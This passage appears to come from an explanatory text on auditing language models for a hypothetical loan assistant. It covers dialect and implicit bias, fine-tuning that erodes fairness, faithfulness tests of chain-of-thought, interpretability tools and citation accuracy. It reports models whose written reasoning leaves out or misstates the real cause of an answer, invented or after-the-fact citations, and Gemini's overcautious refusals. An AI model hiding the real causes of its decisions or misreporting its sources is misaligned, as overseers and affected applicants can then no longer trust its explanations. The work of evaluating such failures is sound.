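Training can remove prejudice from a model's statements about a group without removing it from the model's judgements of people. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested for both. Some prompts named African Americans, while others only quoted a sentence in African American Language, such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". The study measured which adjectives the model associated with the group or the speaker, and compared the results for the quoted sentences with those for equivalent sentences in mainstream English.

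Unlike its predecessor GPT-3, GPT-3.5 was trained on human feedback. The table shows how favourable each model's strongest associations were, on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| Prompt | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Names African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Quotes the dialect only | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The first change was large and the second could easily be due to chance. The two models differ in more than human feedback, so the comparison can't isolate its effect. It does show that a test naming the group would have recorded clear progress and missed the remaining bias.

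The dialect also affected decisions. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a short text by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American Language and 62.1% when it was in mainstream English. These trials were unrealistic, but a lender might well let its assistant read an applicant's covering letter, and dialect could affect that decision too.

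Hofmann and colleagues suggest that feedback training didn't help because the usual datasets contain no examples that teach equal treatment of dialects. The training may even make that treatment less equal. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that reward models, which score answers during preference training, often rate texts in African American Language lower and are about 4% less accurate on them.

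Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, found a similar split in GPT-4. On the ambiguous questions in BBQ, it correctly answered that it lacked the information 98% of the time. They then gave it a list of words and told it to write one of two group labels next to each. They scored the result as

$$\text{bias} = \frac{N(a, X_a)}{N(a, X_a)+N(a, X_b)} + \frac{N(b, X_b)}{N(b, X_a)+N(b, X_b)} - 1$$

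where $N(a, X_a)$ is the number of words stereotypically linked to group $a$ that the model gave to group $a$. In one reply, GPT-4 labelled seven school subjects "girl", five of them in the arts and humanities, and seven "boy", five of them in science and mathematics. The score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43, where 0 is unbiased and 1 is fully stereotyped. Across eight models, Bai and colleagues found significant bias for 19 of 21 stereotypes.

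Such scores may not reveal prejudice. The task forces a choice between two labels, and the strongest racial results came from the words "black" and "dark", which also have gloomy meanings unrelated to race. Bias was weaker with African names. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that psychologists have long disagreed about what the human version of this test measures.

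The decision tests are more relevant to the lender. When Bai and colleagues asked GPT-4 to recommend one of two candidates for an executive job and the other for a secretarial job, it more often recommended the White candidate for the executive job. An earlier version of the study, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), also used yes-or-no questions about one person at a time, and the answers showed much less bias. Decisions tended to be more discriminatory when word-association scores were higher. But GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, so its word choices may have influenced the decisions that followed.

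In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had models rate 2,019 tweets in African American Language, and translations with the same meaning, from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The gap in ratings between dialects was generally larger when a model saw both versions together. The three main models date from 2024, so these results don't establish how the leading models of 2026 behave.

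They also tried to remove the bias by counterfactual fine-tuning. They recorded the score that the model gave each mainstream version on its own, then trained it to give both versions that score. This narrowed the gap on several traits, including sophistication, when the model rated tweets one at a time, but not consistently when it rated them side by side. If the lender's assistant assesses applications separately but later has to rank applicants for a limited fund, evidence that the separate assessments are fair won't show that the ranking is.

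### When a difference should matter

Swapping groups and penalising gaps both assume that group membership is irrelevant to the decision, which isn't always true. Suppose the law forbids lending to anyone under 18. If a swap changes an approved applicant's age from 40 to 17 in the training data and keeps the approval, the assistant learns to approve illegal loans.

In 2025, Angelina Wang and colleagues coined the term "difference awareness" for the ability to recognise when groups should be treated differently. They distinguished questions of fact, such as what a law requires, from questions of value, such as whether a group deserves extra protection. After testing ten models, they warned that existing ways to reduce bias can backfire on such questions.

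The counterfactual gap can't detect this failure, because an assistant whose answers don't depend on age has a gap of zero. BBQ can detect a crude version of it, because a model that always answered "unknown" would get all the answerable questions wrong. But BBQ supplies the relevant facts in the question, so it wouldn't show whether the assistant has learned that a legal age limit exists. The lender needs test pairs where the correct decisions differ, as well as pairs where they match.

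In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people, after users asked for German soldiers of the Second World War and received some who were Black or Asian. Google explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong. It also said the model had become far too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

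"Tuning" could mean further training or added instructions, so the case isn't clear evidence about fine-tuning. It does show that a mistake can improve a fairness score. If fairness were measured by skew from equal shares for each ethnic group, the ethnically varied soldiers would have scored better than historically accurate ones.

### Later training can undo fairness

The lender might start with a fair model and fine-tune it for some other purpose, such as a friendlier tone. In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) tested how such harmless training affects fairness. They fine-tuned four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on two popular collections of conversations and analysed 235 of the resulting models on a shortened version of BBQ.

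Fairness fell overall. On the ambiguous questions, a quarter of the versions lost about 13 percentage points of accuracy or more, and a quarter of the Llama versions lost about 30 or more. The models became more likely to pick a person without evidence. Accuracy fell most on questions about sexual orientation and nationality. Training on programming exercises also reduced accuracy on the ambiguous questions, so the problem isn't limited to training on conversations.

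BBQ could detect this loss of caution, but a safety test might have missed it. Changes in bias on the ambiguous questions were not significantly related to changes in how often the models responded safely to harmful requests. BBQ would itself have missed any change in dialect bias, because its questions name the groups openly.

Of the training methods compared, LoRA and IA³, a related method that rescales some of the model's internal vectors, did the least damage. Two methods that place trained vectors in front of the input did the most damage. Taraghi and colleagues suggest that LoRA and IA³ leave more of the model's earlier training intact.

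That is a drawback if the earlier model was biased. Das, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *Low-rank finetuning for LLMs*, tried to remove toxic and stereotyped completions from Llama-2 7B and the smaller OPT 1.3B by training them on harmless replacements. Full fine-tuning removed most of the harmful completions, while LoRA at low ranks left most of them in place. These were single runs on old models, and the same model wrote the replacements and judged the results, which may favour whichever version imitated that model most closely. The experiment also doesn't show whether LoRA undoes earlier fairness training, because the starting models were already biased. Together, the two studies suggest that the lender could use LoRA to add a skill to a fair model, but should check the rank carefully if the purpose is to remove a bias.

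Fine-tuning on examples that are fair in themselves can still teach a model unfair behaviour. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on about 1,000 questions where choosing by sex is normal, such as which animals to keep for breeding. They then asked the models questions about people, including some about fairness at work. Another model judged that 0.6% to 3.4% of the answers violated gender equality before fine-tuning, and 29.2% to 51.1% did afterwards. On three general tests of the models' behaviour, the rate of bad answers never exceeded 3.3%, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the problem.

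The cause seems to be the same kind of overlap that lets new facts interfere with similar old ones. The model represents questions about employees and questions about cattle in similar ways, so training on one also shifts its answers to the other. When Bakman and colleagues altered the training questions' representations to reduce this similarity, most of the models produced far fewer bad answers.

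The researchers had built the test questions to resemble the training questions, so the figures show that this can happen but not how often. But a milder version appeared with Dolly, a public collection of instructions and answers. The researchers picked out 391 examples that involve choosing between options, such as which vehicle to avoid if you don't want a flat tyre. Models trained on these were more likely to name a kind of job applicant to avoid than models trained on 391 random examples from the same collection. A lender could easily do something similar by training its assistant to rank cars as security for a loan.

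Mixing in general safety examples didn't reliably prevent the problem. In a parallel experiment on privacy, even 4,000 of them didn't prevent it, while 50 examples of correct behaviour in the affected area returned the error rate to its original level. The lender could therefore add examples of fair decisions about applicants to the car-ranking data, but it would first have to realise that ranking cars might affect how the assistant treats people.

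## Does a model's written reasoning show why it gave its answer?

The easiest way for the lender to find out why the loan assistant declined an application is to prompt it for reasoning before the decision or an explanation afterwards. Only reasoning written before the decision can influence it, but a later explanation may still describe the causes correctly.

Either kind can read well and still mislead. In the hiring experiments by Karvonen and Marks, the models' decisions changed with the applicant's race, but their reasoning never gave race as a reason. Nobody can yet read the causes of an answer from a model's computation, so researchers test explanations indirectly. They introduce a known cause and check whether the reasoning mentions it, damage the reasoning and see whether the answer changes, or check whether the explanation helps predict the model's other answers.

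### Planting a hint

In a hint test, a researcher asks a multiple-choice question twice. The second time, the prompt includes a cue that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option B. If the model switches to B, the cue probably caused the switch, and a faithful account should say so. The score is

$$\text{faithfulness rate} = \frac{\text{switched answers whose reasoning admits the hint}}{\text{answers that switched to the hinted option}}$$

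Suppose a researcher asks 1,000 questions, the model switches to the hinted option on 200, and its reasoning mentions the hint's influence in 80 of those. The rate is 80/200 = 40%. The other 800 questions don't count because the hint had no visible effect on the model's answers.

Some of the 200 answers may have switched by chance. *From Plausible to Actionable*, a position paper, criticises faithfulness tests for ignoring variation between runs. If 20 of the answers switched by chance, there was no influence for the written reasoning to mention in those cases, and the rate of mention among the other 180 would be 80/180 = 44%.

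Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They found that models followed biases in the prompt, such as a pattern in the position of the correct option, without mentioning them in their reasoning. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two models trained to reason at length. The written reasoning mentioned using the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

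Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions. The rates ran from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with the models' size. The kind of hint mattered a great deal:

| What the hint told the model | Share of switches where the reasoning admitted it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
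| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data tags in the prompt list this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

The models' written reasoning was most likely to mention a hint when the hint looked like cheating and least likely when it applied social pressure. This is worrying for a lender, because a colleague's note in the file ("I'd turn this one down") is much more like the professor's opinion than a stolen answer key.

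DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its rate in the 2025 test. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed between tests, and the two studies judged admissions differently. The method of judging admissions can substantially affect the results. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three automatic classifiers to the same 10,276 switched answers and got overall rates of 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7%. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first among the 12 models under one classifier and seventh under another.

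The classifiers gave different results because some looked for any mention of the hint, while others checked whether the reasoning depended on it. For the professor hint, one method counted the model as admitting the hint's influence in 97.3% of the switches, and another in 53.9%. A model can write that a professor favours B and then argue for B as if the professor's view had played no part. A faithfulness rate therefore means little unless it is reported with the hints and classifier used.

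Young also searched for words such as "professor" separately in the models' working and in their final answers. The words appeared in the working in about 87.5% of the switched cases, but in the final answer in only 28.6%. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets this as suppression, but the prompt asked the models only to pick an option, so the final answers had little need to list influences. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer misses most of the mentions. The lender should therefore keep the working, where the provider makes it available, as well as the short reason it sends to the applicant.

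### Does silence mean that the account is false?

Every explanation leaves something out, so reasoning that doesn't mention a hint could be incomplete but otherwise true. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, make this case against hint tests. They first reproduced the usual result with three small models, whose reasoning omitted the hint in at least 80% of the switched cases. Then they looked for signs that the reasoning in those cases was still informative.

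One approach was to sample many responses to each question. If $n$ responses switch to the hinted answer and $c$ of them admit the hint, the chance that at least one of $k$ randomly chosen responses admits it is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

With the professor hint, this chance rose to almost 90% for Gemma 3 4B when $k$ was 16 but stayed below 50% for the other two models. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that models often failed to mention the hint because their written reasoning was incomplete. Extra samples barely raised the chance when the hints were in data tags or in black squares beside the answers.

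The 90% is less reassuring for an applicant, who receives one explanation rather than 16. If each response had a 13% chance of disclosing the hint, the chance of at least one disclosure in 16 would be $1 - 0.87^{16}$, or 89%, but a single explanation would leave out the hint 87% of the time.

Their other evidence is better. They took reasoning that didn't mention the hint and replaced it with three dots. The answer often changed, in over 20% of cases in many settings and up to 60% in one, so the reasoning had helped to produce those answers. They also found that a hint could affect the answer partly through reasoning that didn't mention it.

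Similarly, Aisha's name might lead the lender's assistant to look harder for weaknesses in her file. It might then write about her short time in the job and refer her because of what it wrote. The reason it gave would be a real cause of the decision, but the account would leave out why the assistant dwelt on that point for her and not for Emily. A credit analyst checking the argument might find the explanation adequate, but it would be useless to someone checking for discrimination.

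Zaman and Srivastava claim only that a model's failure to mention a planted hint doesn't prove its reasoning unfaithful, and their results support this. Mentioning the hint doesn't prove the reasoning faithful either, because the model may still omit other influences, and hint tests can't detect influences that researchers didn't plant. The tests also work only when the hint changes the model's answer, so they will become less informative as models learn to ignore crude hints.

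### Damaging the reasoning

Tamera Lanham and colleagues took a different approach in 2023, altering the reasoning of Claude models and then asking for the answer. They used several kinds of change:

- **Cutting it short.** If the model gives the same answer after the first sentence, it didn't need the rest.
- **Adding a mistake.** If the assistant's working now puts an income at £24,000 instead of £34,000 and the recommendation stays the same, the assistant isn't following its working.
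- **Paraphrasing it.** If new wording with the same meaning changes the answer, then something other than the meaning mattered.

The answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes between needing the reasoning and being constrained by it. A model might do badly without written reasoning but still give the same answer when that reasoning contains an error.

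Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested 16 leading models by removing one sentence of reasoning at a time. They call the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer "necessity", and the share that reproduce the answer when given alone "sufficiency". Their overall score is

$$\text{necessity} \times (1 - \text{sufficiency})$$

If removing two of six sentences changes the answer, and one of the six is enough alone, the score is 2/6 × (1 − 1/6) = 0.28.

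Most general-purpose models scored close to zero. When GPT-5.4 judged whether a review was positive or negative, removing a sentence from its reasoning changed its answer 0.1% of the time. Basu and Chakraborty call such reasoning decorative. They call reasoning scaffolding when it improves accuracy but no particular sentence seems to matter. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 55 points on school mathematics by reasoning first, but removing a sentence changed only 3.6% of its answers. Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning genuine when it improves accuracy and its individual sentences matter.

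Basu and Chakraborty also report that models trained by reinforcement learning to reason, such as OpenAI's o4-mini, use their written steps to reach their answers. On the reviews, o4-mini had a necessity of 88.3% and a sufficiency of 1.6%. These figures are hard to believe, because the prompt still contained the review and there were only two possible answers, so random guessing would have reproduced the original answer about half the time. A rate of 1.6% suggests that most replies contained no answer that the software could read, and the test would count each of those as a changed answer. Basu and Chakraborty had already found one such problem on a news task, where Claude Opus's necessity fell from 73% to 3.5% after they corrected the software that read the answers.

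Unreadable answers raise the necessity score, so they can't explain the low scores, but repetition can. If the assistant writes "Her income is £34,000" and then "£34,000 is above the £30,000 minimum", deleting the first sentence loses no information. Basu and Chakraborty reply that a model with $k$ independent routes to its answer has a necessity of at most $1/k$, so GPT-5.4's 0.1% would imply at least 1,000 routes, which is absurd. But their inequality implies at most 1,000 routes, and two would be enough to explain the low score, since removing a sentence from one route leaves the other intact.

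Tests that remove reasoning can also rank models in the wrong order. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) checked one such measure on two models, and the more faithful model scored worse.

Asking DeepSeek-V3.2 to justify its reasoning steps made its answers depend on them only slightly more. Basu and Chakraborty told the model to explain why each step was necessary and what would change without it. It wrote more about why the steps mattered, and the average number of steps rose from 12.3 to 17.6, but necessity rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%.

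### Easy and hard questions

Low necessity may be harmless on an easy question. A model that can classify "very, very slow" as a complaint without written reasoning may still write reasoning that describes the review correctly. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites earlier research in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to get the answer. It also cites evidence that models often continue writing long after they have reached an answer.

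Basu and Chakraborty's tests on artificial reviews showed a similar pattern. When a review had a single clear cue, removing a sentence changed the answers of three general-purpose models 3% to 18% of the time. When the cues conflicted, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story, removing a sentence changed the answers 28% to 35% of the time. The lender can therefore expect to learn more from the assistant's reasoning about a borderline application than about an obvious one.

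However, a name is also most likely to change the decision in borderline cases. In such a case, the assistant could need its reasoning to weigh a good income against a missed payment. It could report both correctly and still let a name it doesn't mention change the decision.

A correct answer doesn't guarantee faithful reasoning. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) measured how much each reasoning step affected what the model wrote next and compared this with how much it should have, given the logic of the argument. On mathematical and multi-step questions, unfaithful reasoning consistently went with greater uncertainty about the answer, but was only weakly or inconsistently related to whether the answer was right.

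### Predicting other decisions

If the assistant explains that it declined someone because of low income, a reader should be able to predict that a higher income would help. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this idea into a test. One model answers a question and explains its answer. Five other models then predict how it will answer a similar question, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

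$$\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, the explanation has delivered 5 of the possible 20 points, or 25%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, from tasks that included predicting heart disease, staff departures and whether someone earned more than $50,000. In most tasks, each pair described two real cases that differed in at most two features. The explanations produced 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, even stronger ones.

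In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. GPT-5.2 faced a choice between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women swapped places, it swerved into the men.

Such cases did not mostly involve protected characteristics. In the income task, changing someone's education made a highly misleading explanation about 1.4 times as likely, while changing sex, race or age made no real difference. Mayne and colleagues suggest that the problem comes mainly from models' difficulty in describing how they use complicated information, rather than from concealed prejudice. But if race seldom changes an answer, an explanation that omits it will seldom cause a wrong prediction, so this test could easily miss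 a small bias that affects many applicants.

Results were less encouraging with ordinary chatbot requests. In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues took prompts mostly from real conversations and had the models answer each one 30 times. An AI agent picked out surprising behaviour, tried different edits to the prompt and measured how often the behaviour still occurred. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 answers. The variable names "max" and "min" had caused the mistake. When the agent changed them to "a" and "b", it appeared in only one of 30 answers.

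A model's written reasoning can state the wrong cause for its answer. In one test, the small model Qwen3-8B was asked to choose two shows from a list of 14. It always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. But the show came first in the list, and when it came last, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 answers.

They also found reasoning that left out the cause of the answer. A user asked for an alternative history in which Woodrow Wilson was a fascist dictator, and the model wrote about the real, peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 answers. In 27, the reasoning did not cover how to portray Wilson. When a fictional name replaced Wilson's, the peace-seeking leader appeared in only 3 answers.

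Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether explanations helped other models predict which edits would change the behaviour. Explanations from models without special training did not help. This contrasts with the results of Mayne and colleagues, who used a very different task. They asked for yes-or-no judgements on a short list of facts, while Karvonen and colleagues searched for unexpected behaviour in open-ended writing. An earlier study, *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024), had also found that faithfulness depended on the model and the task. A loan application looks more like the task Mayne and colleagues used, so the lender has some reason to expect useful explanations, but it would have to test its own assistant to find out.

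### Do interpretability tools help?

Researchers can examine a model's internal representations instead of trusting what it writes. Karvonen and colleagues gave a predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, three tools for doing this. One is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, one describes the activations in words, and one breaks them down into labelled features. None of the tools improved Claude's predictions over reading the conversation alone. The result was the same with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as predictors.

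The tools usually identified the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. The tool that describes activations in words explicitly identified that part of the prompt as the cause of the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

The tools have still helped auditors find odd behaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. In those cases, an out-of-place concept shows up in the activations. In ordinary use, the cause of the model's behaviour is often a normal part of the prompt, so nothing stands out. The predictors could also only read the activations, because changing them would have come close to running the experiment whose result they had to predict.

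### Finding the smallest change that matters

The lender can also run such experiments itself instead of relying on the model's account. A simple method is to score each word of the input by its importance, for instance by deleting it and measuring how the output changes. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, calls this a highlight explanation. But scores for single words can miss effects that depend on several words together.

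Suppose the assistant declines an applicant who has an income below the minimum and an unpaid debt, either of which is enough for a refusal. Raising only the income or clearing only the debt would not change the decision, so a test that changed only the income would wrongly label "low income" an unfaithful reason. The smallest change that leads to approval is to raise the income and clear the debt together.

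Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, search for such sets in the prompts of generative models. Let $f(S)$ be the score of prompt $S$ over repeated runs, such as the share of refusals, and let $t$ be a threshold. A set of words or sentences $E$ explains the behaviour if

$$f(S \setminus E) < t < f(S)$$

and no smaller part of $E$ would also bring the score below $t$. The search works like this:

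1. Run the original prompt several times, have a classifier score the outputs, and combine the scores. If the result is not above the threshold, there is nothing to explain.
2. Replace one word or sentence with underscores, run the prompt again and record the new score. Do this for each word or sentence in turn.
3. Record every single replacement that brings the score below the threshold.
4. Try combinations of the remaining parts, smallest first, skipping any that contain an explanation already found.

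An application with 20 entries has over a million possible combinations, so the search needs a limit. Goethals and colleagues stopped it after 60 seconds.

In one experiment, two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 1B, wrote news stories from headlines, and a classifier judged the political slant of each story. Given a headline about Robert F. Kennedy Jr. challenging Donald Trump to a debate, each model wrote right-leaning stories in 8 of 10 runs. Hiding "RFK" reduced the number of right-leaning stories to 3 for Llama, and hiding "Trump" reduced it to 0 for OLMo.

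Hiding the word "to" also reduced OLMo's count, to 1. "To" seems unlikely to carry a political slant, so the underscores themselves may have disrupted the headline. Ten runs are also too few to rule out chance. Suppose a ten-word headline produces right-leaning stories 60% of the time whichever word is hidden. Each word then has a 17% chance of scoring below 5 out of 10, and the chance that at least one does is 84%. Goethals and colleagues used 100 runs to study toxic outputs, which were rare, and a lender would also need many runs for borderline decisions.

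Still, words that often appeared in the explanations did affect whether OLMo's stories leaned right. OLMo wrote right-leaning stories for 49.8% of new headlines chosen because they contained many of these words, compared with 38.3% of random headlines. Replacing the words with synonyms reduced the rate to 31.4%. The first comparison may partly reflect the subjects of the headlines, but swapping in synonyms kept the subjects roughly the same.

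For the loan assistant, realistic replacements would work better than underscores. An application with a hidden income is incomplete, and the assistant might refer it for that reason alone. The lender could try a slightly higher income, a different postcode or another name. The lender wouldn't need a classifier, since "approve", "decline" and "refer" are easy to count.

The search can expose an influence that the assistant's reasoning never mentions, and it works even with models whose internals the lender can't access. But it covers only what is in the prompt, and several equally small changes may each reverse the same decision, so somebody has to choose which to tell the applicant. It also doesn't show how the model used the information. If a different postcode turns a refusal into an approval, the lender knows that the postcode mattered, but not whether the model treated it as a sign of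 local house prices or of the applicant's ethnicity.

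## Do citations show where an answer came from?

A system that retrieves documents can give readers something easier to check than the model's reasoning: a source for each sentence. If the loan assistant tells an applicant that part-time income counts after six months, it can cite the page with that rule. A citation can fail in several ways, though, so it helps to keep four questions apart:

- Does the source exist?
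- Does it support the sentence?
- Does every claim that needs a source have one?
- Did the model use the source to write the sentence?

A reader can settle most of these questions by comparing the answer with its sources, but needs an experiment to find out whether the model used a source.

### Does the source exist?

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the web addresses that ten commercial systems cited. It counted an address as invented if it didn't work and had no saved copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. By that test, each system had invented between 3% and 13% of its addresses. The archive is incomplete, so some of those pages may once have existed.

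Research agents, which search repeatedly and write long reports, invented 10.7% of the web addresses they cited, compared with 4.8% for models that only search before answering. The gap comes from Google's agent, which supplied nearly three-quarters of the agents' addresses and invented 13.3% of its own. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, a lower share than most of the simpler models.

Dead links are fairly easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three newer models a link-checking tool, the share of dead links in their answers fell below 1%. For GPT-5.1, it fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. The tool couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of links, often because the site blocked automated visits. Checking references is easier for the lender, because its assistant cites passages from the lender's own index, and ordinary software can reject any reference that isn't in the index.

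### Citation precision and recall

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined two measures that later audits still use:

$$\text{citation recall} = \frac{\text{sentences that their citations fully support}}{\text{sentences that need support}}$$

$$\text{citation precision} = \frac{\text{citations that support their sentence}}{\text{all citations}}$$

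Citation recall is different from search recall. Liu and colleagues required support for every statement about the outside world, however obvious it seems. A citation that supports only part of a sentence counts towards precision if the sentence's citations together support all of it and none does so alone.

Suppose the assistant writes this five-sentence answer:

| Sentence | Passages cited | Contents of the passages |
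|---|---|---|
| You need an income of at least £30,000. | 1 | The £30,000 minimum |
| Part-time income counts after six months, if you send two payslips. | 2, 3 | The six months in passage 2, the payslips in passage 3 |
| Overtime counts in full. | 4 | Only half of overtime counts |
| You can apply online. | 5, 6 | Online applications in passage 5, opening hours in passage 6 |
| We decide within two working days. | None | – |

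The citations fully support three of the five sentences, so recall is 60%. Four of the six citations (passages 1, 2, 3 and 5) help support their sentence, so precision is 67%. If passage 2 also mentioned the payslips, it would support its sentence on its own and passage 3 would no longer count. Precision would then fall to 50%, although the answer would be just as well supported. Deleting the last sentence would raise recall to 75%, even if that sentence were true and useful.

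### How good are the citations?

In early 2023, Liu and colleagues had people check the answers of four search engines, including Bing Chat and Perplexity. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences in an answer (recall), and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (precision). Answers that readers found more helpful tended to have less accurate citations. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because some engines copied closely from their sources, which makes citations accurate but often makes the answer less relevant to the question.

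Two years later, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2025), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested how AI assistants answer questions about the news. They found serious sourcing problems in 31% of answers and major inaccuracies in 20%. The sourcing problems included both missing and wrong attributions, so the 31% combines failures of recall and precision. The rate also varied by product. Search Engine Journal reports significant sourcing problems in 72% of answers from Google's Gemini and in under 25% for each of the other assistants. The EBU noted some improvement since a BBC test earlier that year. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 2025 figures the following July, though the assistants had changed by then.

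Medical answers have a similar weakness. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, reports that answers tested with SourceCheckup weren't always fully supported, even when their links worked and the model used retrieval.

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models as research agents. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were on the right subject, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims attached to them. When the researchers let the models search more, by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

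These figures may be too harsh. A language model judged the citations, and the software applied each one to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage. A source could therefore fail on a sentence that the agent had not cited it for. The sample may also be smaller than the 130 queries that the paper describes, because success rates such as 96.7% are impossible with 130 queries, while all the reported rates are possible with 30.

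Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, looked for the causes of poor citation recall in three open research systems. In each, some agents search and take notes, and an "orchestrator" assembles the report. Citation recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. Hirsch and colleagues then used the logs to trace faulty sentences to the agent that introduced the error.

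In AI-Q, about 31% of the errors were claims that the agent's own material didn't support. The rest were supported claims with missing or incomplete citations. In TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, 95% of the errors were unsupported claims, often a precise statistic attached to a source that didn't contain it. Low recall can therefore come from unsupported claims or from faulty citation of supported ones. A better prompt might reduce the citation errors. When AI-Q's orchestrator was told not to use information without citations, recall rose from 64.5% to 69.6% on a larger set of questions, but each figure has a standard error of more than 3 points, so the gain could be chance.

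Agents made few mistakes when they summarised one document at a time, but 62% of AI-Q's summaries of several documents at once were faulty.

Summaries can also hide a bad citation. Mody (2026), in *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured citations in a system that summarises retrieved passages before writing the answer. Citation precision was 0.86 against the summaries and 0.12 against the original text. The true gap may be smaller, because the same automatic checker matched the summaries to their sources and scored the citations, and no one verified its accuracy by hand. A lender that shortens its policy pages for the assistant should check citations against the full pages.

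### Citations attached afterwards

A citation can support an answer even if the assistant didn't use the cited source to write it. Suppose the assistant learned in training that lenders usually want three months of bank statements. It could write this from memory, then cite a policy page that contains the same rule. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalisation. They count a citation as faithful only if the source supports the statement and helped to produce it.

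The difference matters when the policy changes, because an assistant that relies on memory may repeat the old rule and cite the new page.

Wallat and colleagues took short phrases from the answers of Command R+, a model designed for retrieval, added them to other passages, and asked the same questions again. The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when they had picked the passage at random, and in 57% when it was a relevant passage that the model hadn't cited before. Because they altered the passages to induce citations, the 57% isn't the share of the model's ordinary citations that are unfaithful.

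Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control to measure how often the model would have cited the passage anyway. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. They then added four words of that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead.

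Citations moved in this way for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. Three versions of the model trained with reinforcement learning to search did no better. Their training rewarded correct answers but did not reward citations that showed where those answers came from.

The planted words do make the passage look like a partial source, and neither experiment shows that the answer came from memory. But both show that a few matching words can be enough to move a citation. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) found something similar inside Llama 3.1 8B, where the decision to cite relied heavily on shallow cues such as matching names.

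### Changing the facts in the source

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested where the answers came from by changing a number, typically a year, throughout the retrieved passages and asking the question again. If the model gave the new number, it had used the passages. If it gave the old one, they counted the answer as coming from memory. The lender's test with an altered minimum income works the same way.

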